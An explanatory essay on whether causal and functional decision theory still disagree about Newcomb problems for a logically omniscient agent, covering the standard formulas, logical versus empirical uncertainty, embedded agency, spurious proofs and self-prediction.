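# Whether Causal and Functional Decision Theory Still Disagree About Newcomb Problems When Agents Are Logically Omniscient

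## Newcomb's problem, three decision theories and two kinds of uncertainty

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. In most versions, the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The versions differ in which probabilities they use. For most choices this makes no difference, but it makes a large difference in Newcomb problems, which are puzzles where some good or bad state of affairs correlates with the agent's choice even though the choice does nothing to cause it.

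Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that has the best expected outcome, conditional on the agent performing it, so it can favor an act that is evidence of a good outcome but does not cause it. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a choice as the output of a function, the agent's decision procedure, and recommends the output that would have the best results if every computation of that function returned it.

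In the original Newcomb problem, CDT recommends taking two boxes and FDT recommends taking one. One proposed explanation is that CDT describes an ideal reasoner who knows every truth of logic and mathematics, while FDT describes a limited reasoner who has yet to work out what her own procedure will output. If so, the theories should agree about an agent who knows all those truths and is uncertain only about the physical world. Whether they do depends on details of the problem and of the formulas.

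### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, imagines a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices. An agent faces two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and she cannot see which. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the second ("one-boxing"). The being has already predicted her choice. If it expected her to take only the second box, it put the million there, and if it expected her to take both, it left the second box empty. She knows all of this.

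| | Box 2 full (one-boxing predicted) | Box 2 empty (two-boxing predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box 2 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

There is a good argument for each choice. The argument for taking one box is that the being has almost certainly foreseen her choice, so she will almost certainly leave with a million dollars if she takes one box and only $1,000 if she takes both. The argument for taking both is that the million is already in the box or it is not, and in either case taking both gets her $1,000 more, as the bottom row of the table shows. Decision theorists call this second argument a dominance argument, because one option does better in every state of the world.

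Nozick returned to the puzzle in Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American*, after reading the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve it. Eighty-nine favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The rest proposed some form of cheating or thought the set-up impossible. Many of the one-boxers objected that dominance arguments work only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and here they are not, since a full box is far more likely given one-boxing. Nozick had considered that rule in 1969 but gave it up because of cases like that of a man who knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency towards scholarship. T had neither the gene nor the tendency. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick thought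 it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because an academic career would be evidence that S was his father. The man's choice gives him evidence about who his father is but has no effect on who his father is.

The gene in this story is a common cause, an earlier event that produces two later ones and so makes them correlate without either causing the other. Correlations of this kind have a feature that matters a good deal for Newcomb problems. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the chapter *Bounded Rationality* gives a homely example. Warm weather makes it likelier that a window is open, and likelier that there are people on the street. Someone who does not know the temperature can therefore treat an open window as evidence of people outside. Someone who already knows that it is warm may learn nothing more from the window:

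P(people | window open and warm) = P(people | warm)

The known fact screens off the correlation, so once that fact is given, one variable is no longer evidence about the other. Similarly, if Nozick's man learned from a genetic test that he carried the gene, and the gene alone accounted for the link between scholarship and disease, his choice of career would be no further evidence about his health.

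Newcomb's problem resembles this story in that the prediction and the choice may share a cause. Nozick suggests that the being might first measure the state of people's brains, and that earlier state would then be a cause of both. The theories disagree about whether this resemblance determines the right choice.

### Three ways to fill in one formula

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the three theories in a common notation. Lightly simplified, the expected utility U of an act a is:

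EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)

FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(F = a)) × u(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "box 2 is full", and Σ sums over all such states. The utility u(a, s) measures how good it is for the agent to do a when s is true, with one dollar counting as one unit. P is the agent's credence function, which assigns each proposition a number between 0 and 1 for how confident she is in it. The variable Act is what she physically does, and the variable F is the output of her decision function, which takes her beliefs as input.

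The three lines differ only in the expression that follows P. EDT uses ordinary conditional probability, P(s | a), which is the probability of s and a together divided by the probability of a. This ratio is defined only if the agent assigns a probability above zero to a, which matters later.

CDT replaces conditioning with an intervention, written "do", which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. The agent needs a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, as well as a credence function. To evaluate an act, she sets the variable Act to that value, which cuts the link between the act and its causes. She then updates everything downstream of the act and leaves everything else unchanged. The being's prediction is not downstream of the act, so its probability does not change.

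CDT also has formulations without graphs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that the agent use the probability of the subjunctive conditional "if she did a, s would obtain." Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Lewis built causation into the states, which he called "dependency hypotheses." Each is a maximally specific account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The agent averages over these hypotheses using her unconditional credences. These versions agree in Newcomb's problem, so there is no need to choose among them yet.

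FDT also uses an intervention, but its rule, in Soares and Levinstein's words, is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." In the FDT graph, arrows run from the function F to the agent's act and to anything else that depends on F, including a prediction made by modelling it.

Suppose now that the being is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. For EDT the calculation runs:

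U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

An EDT agent one-boxes when p × $2,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, or when p exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the main statement of FDT, uses a predictor that is 99% accurate. At that accuracy, one-boxing is worth $990,000 to an EDT agent and two-boxing is worth $11,000.

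For CDT the predictor's accuracy drops out. Let q be the agent's credence that box 2 is full. Since her act does not cause the contents of the box, q is the same under both interventions:

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead for every value of q, which is the dominance argument in arithmetical form. A CDT agent who knows that she follows CDT, and that the predictor knows it too, expects the opaque box to be empty and her payoff to be $1,000. She still takes both boxes, because she calculates that taking only the opaque box would leave her with nothing.

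FDT gives the same values as EDT here, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Setting F to "one box" makes the agent take one box and makes it 99% likely that the predictor filled the opaque box. Setting F to "two boxes" makes that box 99% likely to be empty. EDT uses the 99% because the agent's choice is correlated with the prediction, whereas FDT uses it because the prediction depends on the function that the agent is computing. If the predictor had reached the same accuracy by a method unrelated to that function, the FDT graph would have no arrow from F to the prediction, and FDT would recommend two boxes, as CDT does.

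The three formulas give the same answer when an act is correlated only with things it causes. This is why much of the debate has relied on a story as artificial as Newcomb's problem.

### Subjunctive dependence

FDT adds a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. It holds between two events that would vary together because both depend on the output of the same function. They illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one displays 7,336, an observer can be fairly sure that the other does too, even if the machines differ in design and exchange no signals. The displays match because both machines compute the same sum, not because one display causes the other.

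The agent's decision procedure corresponds to one calculator and the predictor's model of that procedure to the other. The two displays may not always match, because a cosmic ray might disrupt one of the circuits. This weakens the dependence between them without removing it, and FDT can treat a predictor who is right 99 times in 100 in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two calculators can agree without sharing a common cause. Two calculators on Earth have a good deal of history in common, but one on the far side of the universe, built by aliens who discovered arithmetic on their own, would still display the same answer, and no shared event would explain the match. Causal dependence, on their account, is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down what a calculator in Paris displays, the copy depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental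 match does not count as subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

The idea is unproblematic as an explanation of why two calculators agree, but FDT also requires more. To compare her options, the agent has to consider what would follow if her function returned each possible output. A function returns only one output for a given input, so all but one of these suppositions are mathematically false, and it is unclear how an agent who knows every mathematical truth could use them.

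### Not knowing the world and not knowing the answer

An observer can be unsure what a machine will do in two ways. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running an algorithm that the observer knows. If the input was determined by a coin toss she did not see, she has empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a contingent fact. She can't work out how the coin landed by thinking, so she has to look or ask someone who saw it. If she has nothing left to observe, but the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even and she has not done the calculation, she has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a matter that logic or mathematics already settles. She can resolve it by doing the calculation, without any new observations.

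People usually have both kinds of uncertainty at once. The two differ in what would resolve them, not in how strong they are or how they feel. A person may be 50% confident that the coin landed heads and 50% confident that the digit is odd, and would bet on both at the same odds.

Logical omniscience is the absence of the second kind of uncertainty. A logically omniscient agent is certain of every logical and mathematical truth, including the output of any fully specified program on any given input. No one is logically omniscient. *Bounded Rationality* describes a hypothetical offer of £100 to anyone who can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Most people would miss out on the money, even though the answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple facts they are quite sure of.

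### Why probability theory assumes omniscience

The basic rules of standard probability theory describe logically omniscient agents. Pettigrew (2020) sets out these rules for credences in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*. A logical truth gets credence 1 and a logical falsehood gets 0. The credence in "A or B" equals the credence in A plus the credence in B, minus the credence in "A and B".

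These rules imply that if A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A. B can be true either along with A or without it, and these cases exclude each other, so P(B) equals P(A) plus the probability of B without A, which cannot be negative. This is intuitive when A is "it is sunny and windy" and B is "it is sunny". Garrabrant and colleagues apply it to pi. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, then the claim that it is a 7 follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

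The theory assumes logical omniscience whether it assigns probabilities to sentences or to propositions. Elga and Rayo (2021) distinguish these two standard versions in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. In the first, the axioms give every logical truth probability 1. The second often treats propositions as sets of possible worlds. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so it corresponds to the set of all worlds and also gets probability 1. Elga and Rayo place the classic works of both EDT and CDT in the second group, listing Richard Jeffrey's for EDT and those of Lewis and James Joyce for CDT. The dispute between EDT and CDT therefore developed within a framework that leaves no room for logical uncertainty.

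One traditional reason to accept such a demanding framework is the Dutch book argument, which tries to show that any agent who breaks the rules will accept bets that are bound to lose. Suppose that the digit is even, but an agent is 50% confident that it is odd. She should then judge it worth paying 49 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is odd, even though there is no possible world in which it pays out.

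This seems a harsh standard for human beings. Elga and Rayo tell a story in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds to go, Watson learns that the solution is on a note within easy reach. Surely he may look at it, yet on the usual way of applying the theory he is already certain of the solution, so even the slight effort of looking would be wasted. Requiring agents to respect only obvious entailments doesn't fix the theory, because a long proof is a chain of obvious steps. If an agent's confidence never falls at any single step, it is no lower at the last line than at the first.

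Pettigrew's remedy, which develops a proposal by Ian Hacking, is to judge an agent's bets only against the worlds she has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. Someone who has not calculated the digit has ruled out neither answer, so her 49-cent bet is not irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues instead construct an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before it can prove them and revises those probabilities as proofs come in. Both theories are for limited reasoners. Pettigrew still holds that ideal agents, those with no limits on computation or memory, must be logically omniscient, and the test concerns these ideal agents.

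### What an omniscient agent may not know

The ideal agent knows everything that must be true, but this gives her no information about which of the many possible worlds she is in. Newcomb's problem contains many facts that vary between those worlds, and every later test depends on the difference between these facts and necessary truths.

A logically omniscient agent cannot deduce what is in the second box, because no theorem entails that a particular box contains a million dollars. Nor can she deduce whether the predictor studied her brain, studied her neighbour's by mistake, or simply guessed. Which program her own brain runs is also a contingent fact about a physical object. She knows the output of every program that anyone could write down, but to find out which of them her neurons carry out, she would need a brain scan or a long look at her own past behaviour.

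So she can be unsure what she will do without being unsure of any mathematics. Suppose she has narrowed the programs her brain might be running down to two. She is certain that, given the inputs she is receiving, the first outputs "one box" and the second outputs "two boxes". If she is 60% confident that her brain runs the first, then she is 60% confident that she will take one box, and all of her doubt is empirical. If a predictor is right 99% of the time, her credence that box 2 is full is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598.

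With these numbers, EDT and CDT disagree as before. The box is 99% likely to be full conditional on one-boxing and 1% likely conditional on two-boxing, so EDT again values the options at $990,000 and $11,000. CDT holds the chance of a full box fixed at 0.598 for both options and values them at $598,000 and $599,000. Neither calculation requires her to be ignorant of a logical truth.

A logically omniscient agent becomes certain of her own choice if someone tells her which program her brain runs and exactly what inputs it is receiving, because she can then deduce the output. If she is certain to take one box, two-boxing has probability zero, and the ratio in the EDT formula is undefined for it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore leave acts of probability zero out of the EDT comparison, with the odd result that an EDT agent who is certain of either choice will make it. CDT can still compare the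 two acts, because it intervenes on Act regardless of how likely each act is. FDT intervenes on the output of a function, and if the description of that function is complete, an omniscient agent knows the output even if nobody has told her which program her brain runs.

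## The suggestion that the two theories describe different agents

FDT can require a logically omniscient agent to suppose something she knows to be mathematically false, whereas CDT never does. This is one reason to suspect that the theories are not rivals and that each is right for its own kind of agent. Several accounts of how the two kinds of agent differ are easy to confuse, but they have different implications for an agent with no logical uncertainty.

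### Ideal reasoners and bounded reasoners

On the simplest account, CDT is for ideal reasoners and FDT is for bounded ones. An ideal reasoner knows what every program outputs, so she doesn't need a theory about what would happen if a program output something else. A bounded reasoner hasn't yet worked out what her own procedure will output, so she can sensibly ask what would follow from each output she hasn't ruled out. If this is right, neither the one-boxer nor the two-boxer is making a mistake about how to choose. They are a bit like two people who offer different odds on a digit of pi because only one of them has calculated it.

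This hypothesis has no well-known defender, though parts of it are familiar. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) points out that standard Bayesian decision theory, which presupposes logical omniscience, makes no recommendations for realistic reasoners who can solve a problem only approximately. The philosopher William MacAskill mentions an argument that the probabilities in FDT's formula cannot exist, because any probability function must assign probability 1 to every logical truth. His essay, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019), is the source of another account of the disagreement, discussed below. Someone who accepted both points might well conclude that CDT describes logically omniscient agents and FDT describes agents who are not.

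The published remark closest to this hypothesis nearly reverses it. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, which Rob Bensinger posted in 2021, records a conversation between researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, and two philosophers from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, says there that he partly holds the view that an ideal reasoner should follow a form of EDT. She would identify with her algorithm and choose the policy that looked best before her present observations. He regards CDT as an "uglier thing" that gives the same answers in ideal conditions, but whose structure may suit limited reasoners better. He adds that a limited reasoner who pretends to be ideal can end in catastrophe. His colleague Abram Demski replies that a satisfactory ideal of rationality ought to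 give sound advice to limited agents too, in which case there should not be separate theories for the two kinds of reasoner.

Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* is also a direct counterexample to the idea that people disagree about Newcomb's problem only because they have different reasoners in mind. Barnett assumes an agent with unlimited computational resources, who could run any program that halts and see what it returns. Barnett treats CDT, EDT and FDT as competing candidates for the ideal theory of rational choice, which disagree about what an agent should hold fixed when she compares her options. Barnett rejects FDT because its comparisons begin from logical impossibilities, but still thinks that taking one box is rational.

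The hypothesis could still be true despite this, since Barnett might be wrong about what such an agent should do. But if FDT differs from CDT only because FDT's agent is unsure of some logical truths, the two theories should agree once she knows them all.

### Bodies and algorithms

Another account concerns what the agent is. In the *MIRI/OP exchange*, Garrabrant contrasts the thought "I am an algorithm" with the thought "I am a physical object", and says that most decision theorists have not really considered the former. He treats this as one of three independent choices that a decision theory has to make. The others are whether to evaluate options by intervention, as CDT does, or by conditional probability, as EDT does, and whether to update on what the agent has observed or to choose the policy that looked best beforehand. Two options on each of three axes make eight theories:

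| What the agent evaluates | How she evaluates it | Updates on observations | Does not update |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one body does | Intervention | CDT | Updateless CDT |
| What one body does | Conditional probability | EDT | Updateless EDT |
| What the algorithm outputs | Intervention | Timeless decision theory | FDT |
| What the algorithm outputs | Conditional probability | Algorithmic EDT | Updateless algorithmic EDT |

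Timeless decision theory is an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky that FDT replaced. The table classifies FDT by its published formula, but people close to the theory classify it less precisely. Bensinger says that FDT was meant to be algorithmic and updateless but neutral between interventions and conditional probabilities, and that the paper used interventions because they seemed easier to explain. Demski thinks that FDT need not be updateless either. They all regard the algorithmic part as settled.

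Demski also thinks that "algorithm" is slightly the wrong word, because an agent cannot change her whole algorithm and so it makes little sense for her to evaluate different ones. She can think of herself as one physical instance, as all the instances of her that exist, or as a policy, which is a full list of how she would respond to each thing she might observe. Someone could accept that an agent controls all her instances without thinking about policies, and Demski suspects that this has confused some people.

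*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) presents FDT as a version of CDT with two changes: the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, and she considers logical instead of physical causation. With the first change alone, the theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the physical and logical graphs are the same there. At least part of the difference between CDT and FDT therefore does not depend on logic. The prisoner's dilemma between twins requires the second change as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the players are psychological twins in separate rooms, neither one's rule is a physical effect of the other's, so they cooperate only if they choose their rules by considering logical causation.

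One might go further and conclude that CDT and FDT can't be compared because they describe different agents. If an agent is a body, the twins' game has two agents, and each has to decide what to do about the other. If an agent is an algorithm, the game has one agent, located in both rooms. Since a decision problem includes an agent, saying that FDT "does better" than CDT in the twins' game would mean comparing scores from two different games. On this view, we should first decide what an agent is, and then compare decision theories using only the top half of the table or only the bottom half.

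The obvious objection is that a conception of the agent can be wrong. An agent who identified with her genes, for example, would count an identical twin as herself, even though the twin could choose differently. One might likewise accuse a CDT agent of overlooking the exact copy of herself inside the predictor. But someone who thinks that the theories are incomparable can accept that some conceptions are better than others. If conceptions of the agent can be accurate or inaccurate, she can reply, we should compare them on their accuracy, and not choose whichever one makes the followers of a favoured decision theory earn the most money. A CDT agent also need not have overlooked the copy. She can know that it exists and still leave it out of her calculations, because nothing she does now affects it.

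This seems right about the CDT agent, but it undermines the claim that the theories are incomparable. If she and an FDT agent can agree on every fact about the copy, then we can describe Newcomb's problem without using the word "agent". A body is in front of two boxes, a machine ran a certain program last week, and any money goes into that body's bank account. CDT and FDT recommend opposite actions for that body, so they disagree, even if they do so because they differ about what the person should count as herself.

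A logically omniscient agent knows the output of every program, but she still has to decide whether an output in another room is hers to choose, and no theorem settles this. She may also be unsure which other things run her program or one close enough to it. Nick Beckstead, one of the philosophers in the exchange, asks how he would estimate the number of extra votes his own vote brings a presidential candidate if he also "controls" the votes of people who resemble him. Demski answers that he should ask how strongly their decisions correlate with his. Demski expects the number to be small in practice, since few voters reason about decision theory, and those who do should mostly act as if they had one vote each. The size of this group is an empirical question, so even a logically omniscient agent would have to investigate it.

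### Acts and procedures

MacAskill thinks the two theories may be answers to different questions. Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing acts. A utilitarian may hold that the right act is always the one that produces the most wellbeing, but that people should not choose acts by calculating wellbeing, because they will produce more of it by keeping promises and being kind to their friends.

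MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness for acts, but he finds FDT harder to place. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT by its results, and he quotes passages in which they measure those results differently, including by what followers of the theory earn, by average earnings over repeated problems, and by earnings in worlds other than the actual one. He concludes that they are most often asking which procedure would earn an agent the most over her lifetime if she ran it. If so, FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT. He also doubts that FDT is the procedure that would earn the most. Which procedure does best depends on the world, and in a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, an agent should hope to follow a different one. He adds that he does not run any of these theories himself, because his brain could not do the calculations at every moment.

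His own suggestion is global CDT, which applies CDT not only to acts but to anything one can evaluate, including rules, motives and characters. In each case, the right one is the one with the best expected causal consequences. These evaluations can conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates, because other people can often tell what sort of person they are dealing with and treat her accordingly. Global CDT can therefore explain why it pays to be a one-boxer without implying that one-boxing is ever the right act. Similarly, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) proposes that FDT is really a theory of which commitments to make.

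This probably does not fully remove the conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares subtitle their paper "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality", and they intend FDT to guide an agent who is already standing in front of the boxes. A global causal decision theorist would tell her at that point to take both. Demski, in the comments under the *Critique*, gives a more definite standard for theories of this family. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior, meaning her probabilities before she made any observations. He says that in single-player games this standard gives people like him much of what they want "without broaching the topic of logical counterfactuals". Because Demski supports the FDT approach, his remark is useful evidence that much of the dispute with CDT lies outside logic.

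On MacAskill's account, logical omniscience would remove one reason for separating criteria from procedures, because an agent who can do any calculation has no need for rules of thumb. But the reason that matters in Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on how hard the calculations are. The predictor rewards people for being disposed to take one box, and an agent who knows all of mathematics may still do better with that disposition than without it. The best act and the best disposition according to CDT can therefore still differ, and if FDT assesses something closer to dispositions, it should still disagree with CDT about how many boxes to take.

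### Agents inside the world

The last account distinguishes agents by whether they are outside or inside the world they act on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a man called Alexei who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and sees it only through the screen. He can hold the entire game in his head, so he may be unsure which game he is playing, but never how a given game will respond to a given button. Their other agent, Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, and her choice is a fact about it. Most formal theories of rational choice are about agents like Alexei. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so it never considers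 an environment that contains it.

Newcomb problems arise for Emmy because the world can contain other things like her. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether, if there are two Emmys with the same source code and experiences, one should act as though she controlled both. They think the answer depends on where she draws the boundary around "yourself". They mention one possibility, that she should treat exact copies as entirely under her control and similar agents as less so, with her control dropping sharply as similarity decreases, but they do not know how to make this precise.

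The story of Alexei and Emmy makes it easy to confuse two contrasts. Alexei is outside his world and knows every logical fact about it, whereas Emmy is inside hers and lacks that knowledge. To find out which contrast matters, we need a third character, an Emmy who is inside the world but knows every logical truth. She still faces the difficulties. There is still a second Emmy in another room, and if she knows her own source code, and therefore her choice, it is harder to say what would happen if she chose differently. Demski and Garrabrant remark that omniscience "forces the issue" of knowing one's own action, but that the issue remains without omniscience, because a limited agent may also come to know what she will do.

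Some problems cannot be posed to this omniscient Emmy. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* warns that logical omniscience leads to inconsistency when the values of an agent's options depend on what she chooses. Suppose a machine runs an exact copy of her program and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the copy does not choose. If she knows her program, she can deduce which box she will take, and therefore that the money is in the other one. But if she always takes the box she knows contains the money, supposing that she takes either box leads to a contradiction. Newcomb's problem does not have this feature, because the predictor rewards the choice it predicts instead of punishing it.

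### A test

Only the account in terms of ideal and bounded reasoners implies that CDT and FDT should stop disagreeing about an agent who knows every logical truth. We can test this account by taking a problem on which the theories disagree and making the agent certain of every logical truth, while holding fixed the physical set-up, the payoffs, and her credences about contingent facts such as which program her brain runs. Logical uncertainty was responsible for the dispute in that problem if the theories now recommend the same act, but not if their recommendations still differ.

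Making an agent logically omniscient while changing nothing else takes some care. Suppose she is sure that the predictor ran program Q on a certain input last week and filled the second box if and only if Q returned "one box". She is unsure whether the box is full only because she has not worked out what Q returns, although her uncertainty looks empirical. Once she is omniscient, she knows what is in the box. So the test has to hold fixed what she believes about programs, brains and coins, and let her beliefs about the box follow from these. For her to remain unsure about the box, she must be unsure about something empirical, such as which program the predictor ran or whether a hardware fault changed the result.

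We also need to check that the recommendations do not differ because of updating, which has its own column in the table. This is easy in the original Newcomb problem, because the agent learns nothing about the prediction before she chooses. If she could see into the second box, FDT and CDT might disagree only because CDT updates on what she sees and FDT does not. Comparing FDT with updateless CDT would then be more informative.

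Finally, FDT might turn out to give an omniscient agent no recommendation. The two theories would then not disagree about her, but that would not count as agreement. The lack of a recommendation from FDT would not show that she should take two boxes, and a one-boxer could still look, as Barnett does, for a theory that recommends one box without requiring her to suppose anything impossible.

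## Whether functional decision theory can be stated for an agent that knows every logical truth

Before comparing CDT and FDT for a logically omniscient agent, we need to know whether FDT recommends anything to her. Its formula has her consider what would happen if her decision function returned each possible output, but she already knows which output it returns. This raises two problems, only one of which is specific to FDT. People often conflate them by saying only that she knows what she is going to do.

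### Deducing one's own choice

Suppose that the agent's brain runs this program, D:

```
D(problem):
    if problem = "Newcomb", return "one box"
    otherwise, return "two boxes"
```

She can reason as follows:

1. Given the input "Newcomb", D returns "one box".
2. My brain runs D, its input is "Newcomb", and nothing will go wrong with it.
3. So I will take one box.

The agent is certain of line 1 whether or not her own brain runs D. She needs evidence for line 2, and if she doubts it, she still gives two-boxing a probability above zero. But FDT requires her to suppose that D returns "two boxes", and line 1 alone rules that out.

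"My body takes two boxes" is false but could have been true, since her brain might have run another program or a cosmic ray might have disturbed it at the wrong moment. "D returns 'two boxes' in Newcomb's problem" is also false, but it could not have been true, any more than 6,288 and 1,048 could have added up to something other than 7,336. CDT and EDT require her to suppose only the first statement, while FDT requires her to suppose the second. This makes FDT's conditionals counterpossibles, meaning conditionals whose "if" clause is logically or mathematically impossible.

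A realistic decision program would calculate the value of each option and return the best, rather than look up its answer in a list. This makes no difference to the problem, because a longer program still has only one output for each input. However, the FDT program takes the agent's credences as input, and those include a credence about what the program will output. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this self-reference is harmless, since an agent can have a name for the output of her program without knowing what the output is. An omniscient agent does know, so her credences must already contain the answer that the program is about to calculate from them. This is odd but not contradictory, just as the sentence "this sentence has five words" refers to itself and is true.

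### Five dollars or ten

The first statement also causes trouble, though it is milder. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent who cares only about money and may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose she is certain that she will take the $5. Taking the $10 then has probability zero, so its value is undefined in EDT's formula. If she drops that option from the comparison, she takes the $5. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the general point that an EDT agent might do anything, given extreme enough credences about her own acts.

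It is not clear that EDT has this consequence. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz asks why anyone would think that an undefined value is lower than every number. He adds that many writers, including the philosopher Alan Hájek, deny that the value is undefined, because they take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. An infinitely fine dart thrown at a board has zero probability of landing on any particular point. Yet given that it landed on one of two points, it seems fine to say that each has a probability of one half. Similarly, an EDT agent who is certain that she will take one box could think that the second box is 1% likely to be full given that she takes both.

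This only helps with the first kind of falsehood. However unlikely it is that her body takes two boxes, there are possible worlds in which it does, and she can have conditional credences about those worlds. But there are no possible worlds in which D returns "two boxes". The usual axioms for basic conditional probability give every proposition a probability of 1 conditional on a contradiction, so these probabilities can't be used to compare options.

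Perhaps an agent could do without probabilities and compare her options by pure logic. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that tries this. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. "If" here is the material conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. One would expect the program to take the $10. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it takes the $5. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0":

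1. If this statement had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The first half of the statement would then be true. So would the second half, because the program would not take the $10.
3. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the proof system can establish this.
4. According to Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement.
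5. So the statement has a proof, and the program finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The program rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would be worth nothing, which is only vacuously true, because the program doesn't take it. A program that looked for short proofs first would probably do better in this simple case, but spurious proofs can be short too. A logically omniscient agent has the same problem without searching for proofs. She knows which bill she will take, so she knows that every material conditional about taking the other is true, including both "if I take it, I get a fortune" and "if I take it, I get nothing".

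A little doubt about what she will do makes an agent's values defined but not sensible, so it isn't enough to reply that no physical agent is ever quite certain what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. If she learns that a ray has hit her, she will have to pay $1,000 for a check-up. An EDT agent who is nearly sure that she will take the $1 regards taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, expects it to leave her $900 worse off, and so takes the $1.

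Demski and Garrabrant also consider forcing an agent to occasionally pick each option at random, so that she learns from experience what each one leads to. This works well for choosing between dollar bills, but less well for a would-be security guard whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character, because stealing on an unforeseeable random impulse has different results from being a thief. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, if the predictor cannot foresee the random choices, they will not correlate with the contents of the box, and an agent who learns from them will conclude that taking both boxes gains her $1,000. So this method gives a logically omniscient agent something she can coherently suppose, but it does not recommend one-boxing, as FDT was meant to.

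### Declining to predict oneself

Some philosophers think that an agent should have no credences about her own options while she is deliberating. Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction, and Spohn held that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between.

One of Levi's arguments is especially relevant to ideal agents. Suppose an agent knows her own values and is sure that she will choose rationally. She can then work out which options would be irrational and be sure that she won't take them. Levi thought that if she is sure she won't do something, it is not really an option for her. Only the best options would then be left, so telling her to choose the best would be empty advice. Another argument is that we usually measure people's credences by the bets they would accept, but a large bet that I will take one box gives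 me a new reason to take one box.

Hájek replies that the problem with bets is a problem with measurement. A thermometer that warms the water does not show that the water had no temperature. He also finds it strange that a person could have credences about what her friends will choose, and about her own choices last week and next week, but lose her credences about a choice as soon as she starts thinking about it. This seems right, at least about ordinary people, who can often predict quite well what they will order while still reading the menu.

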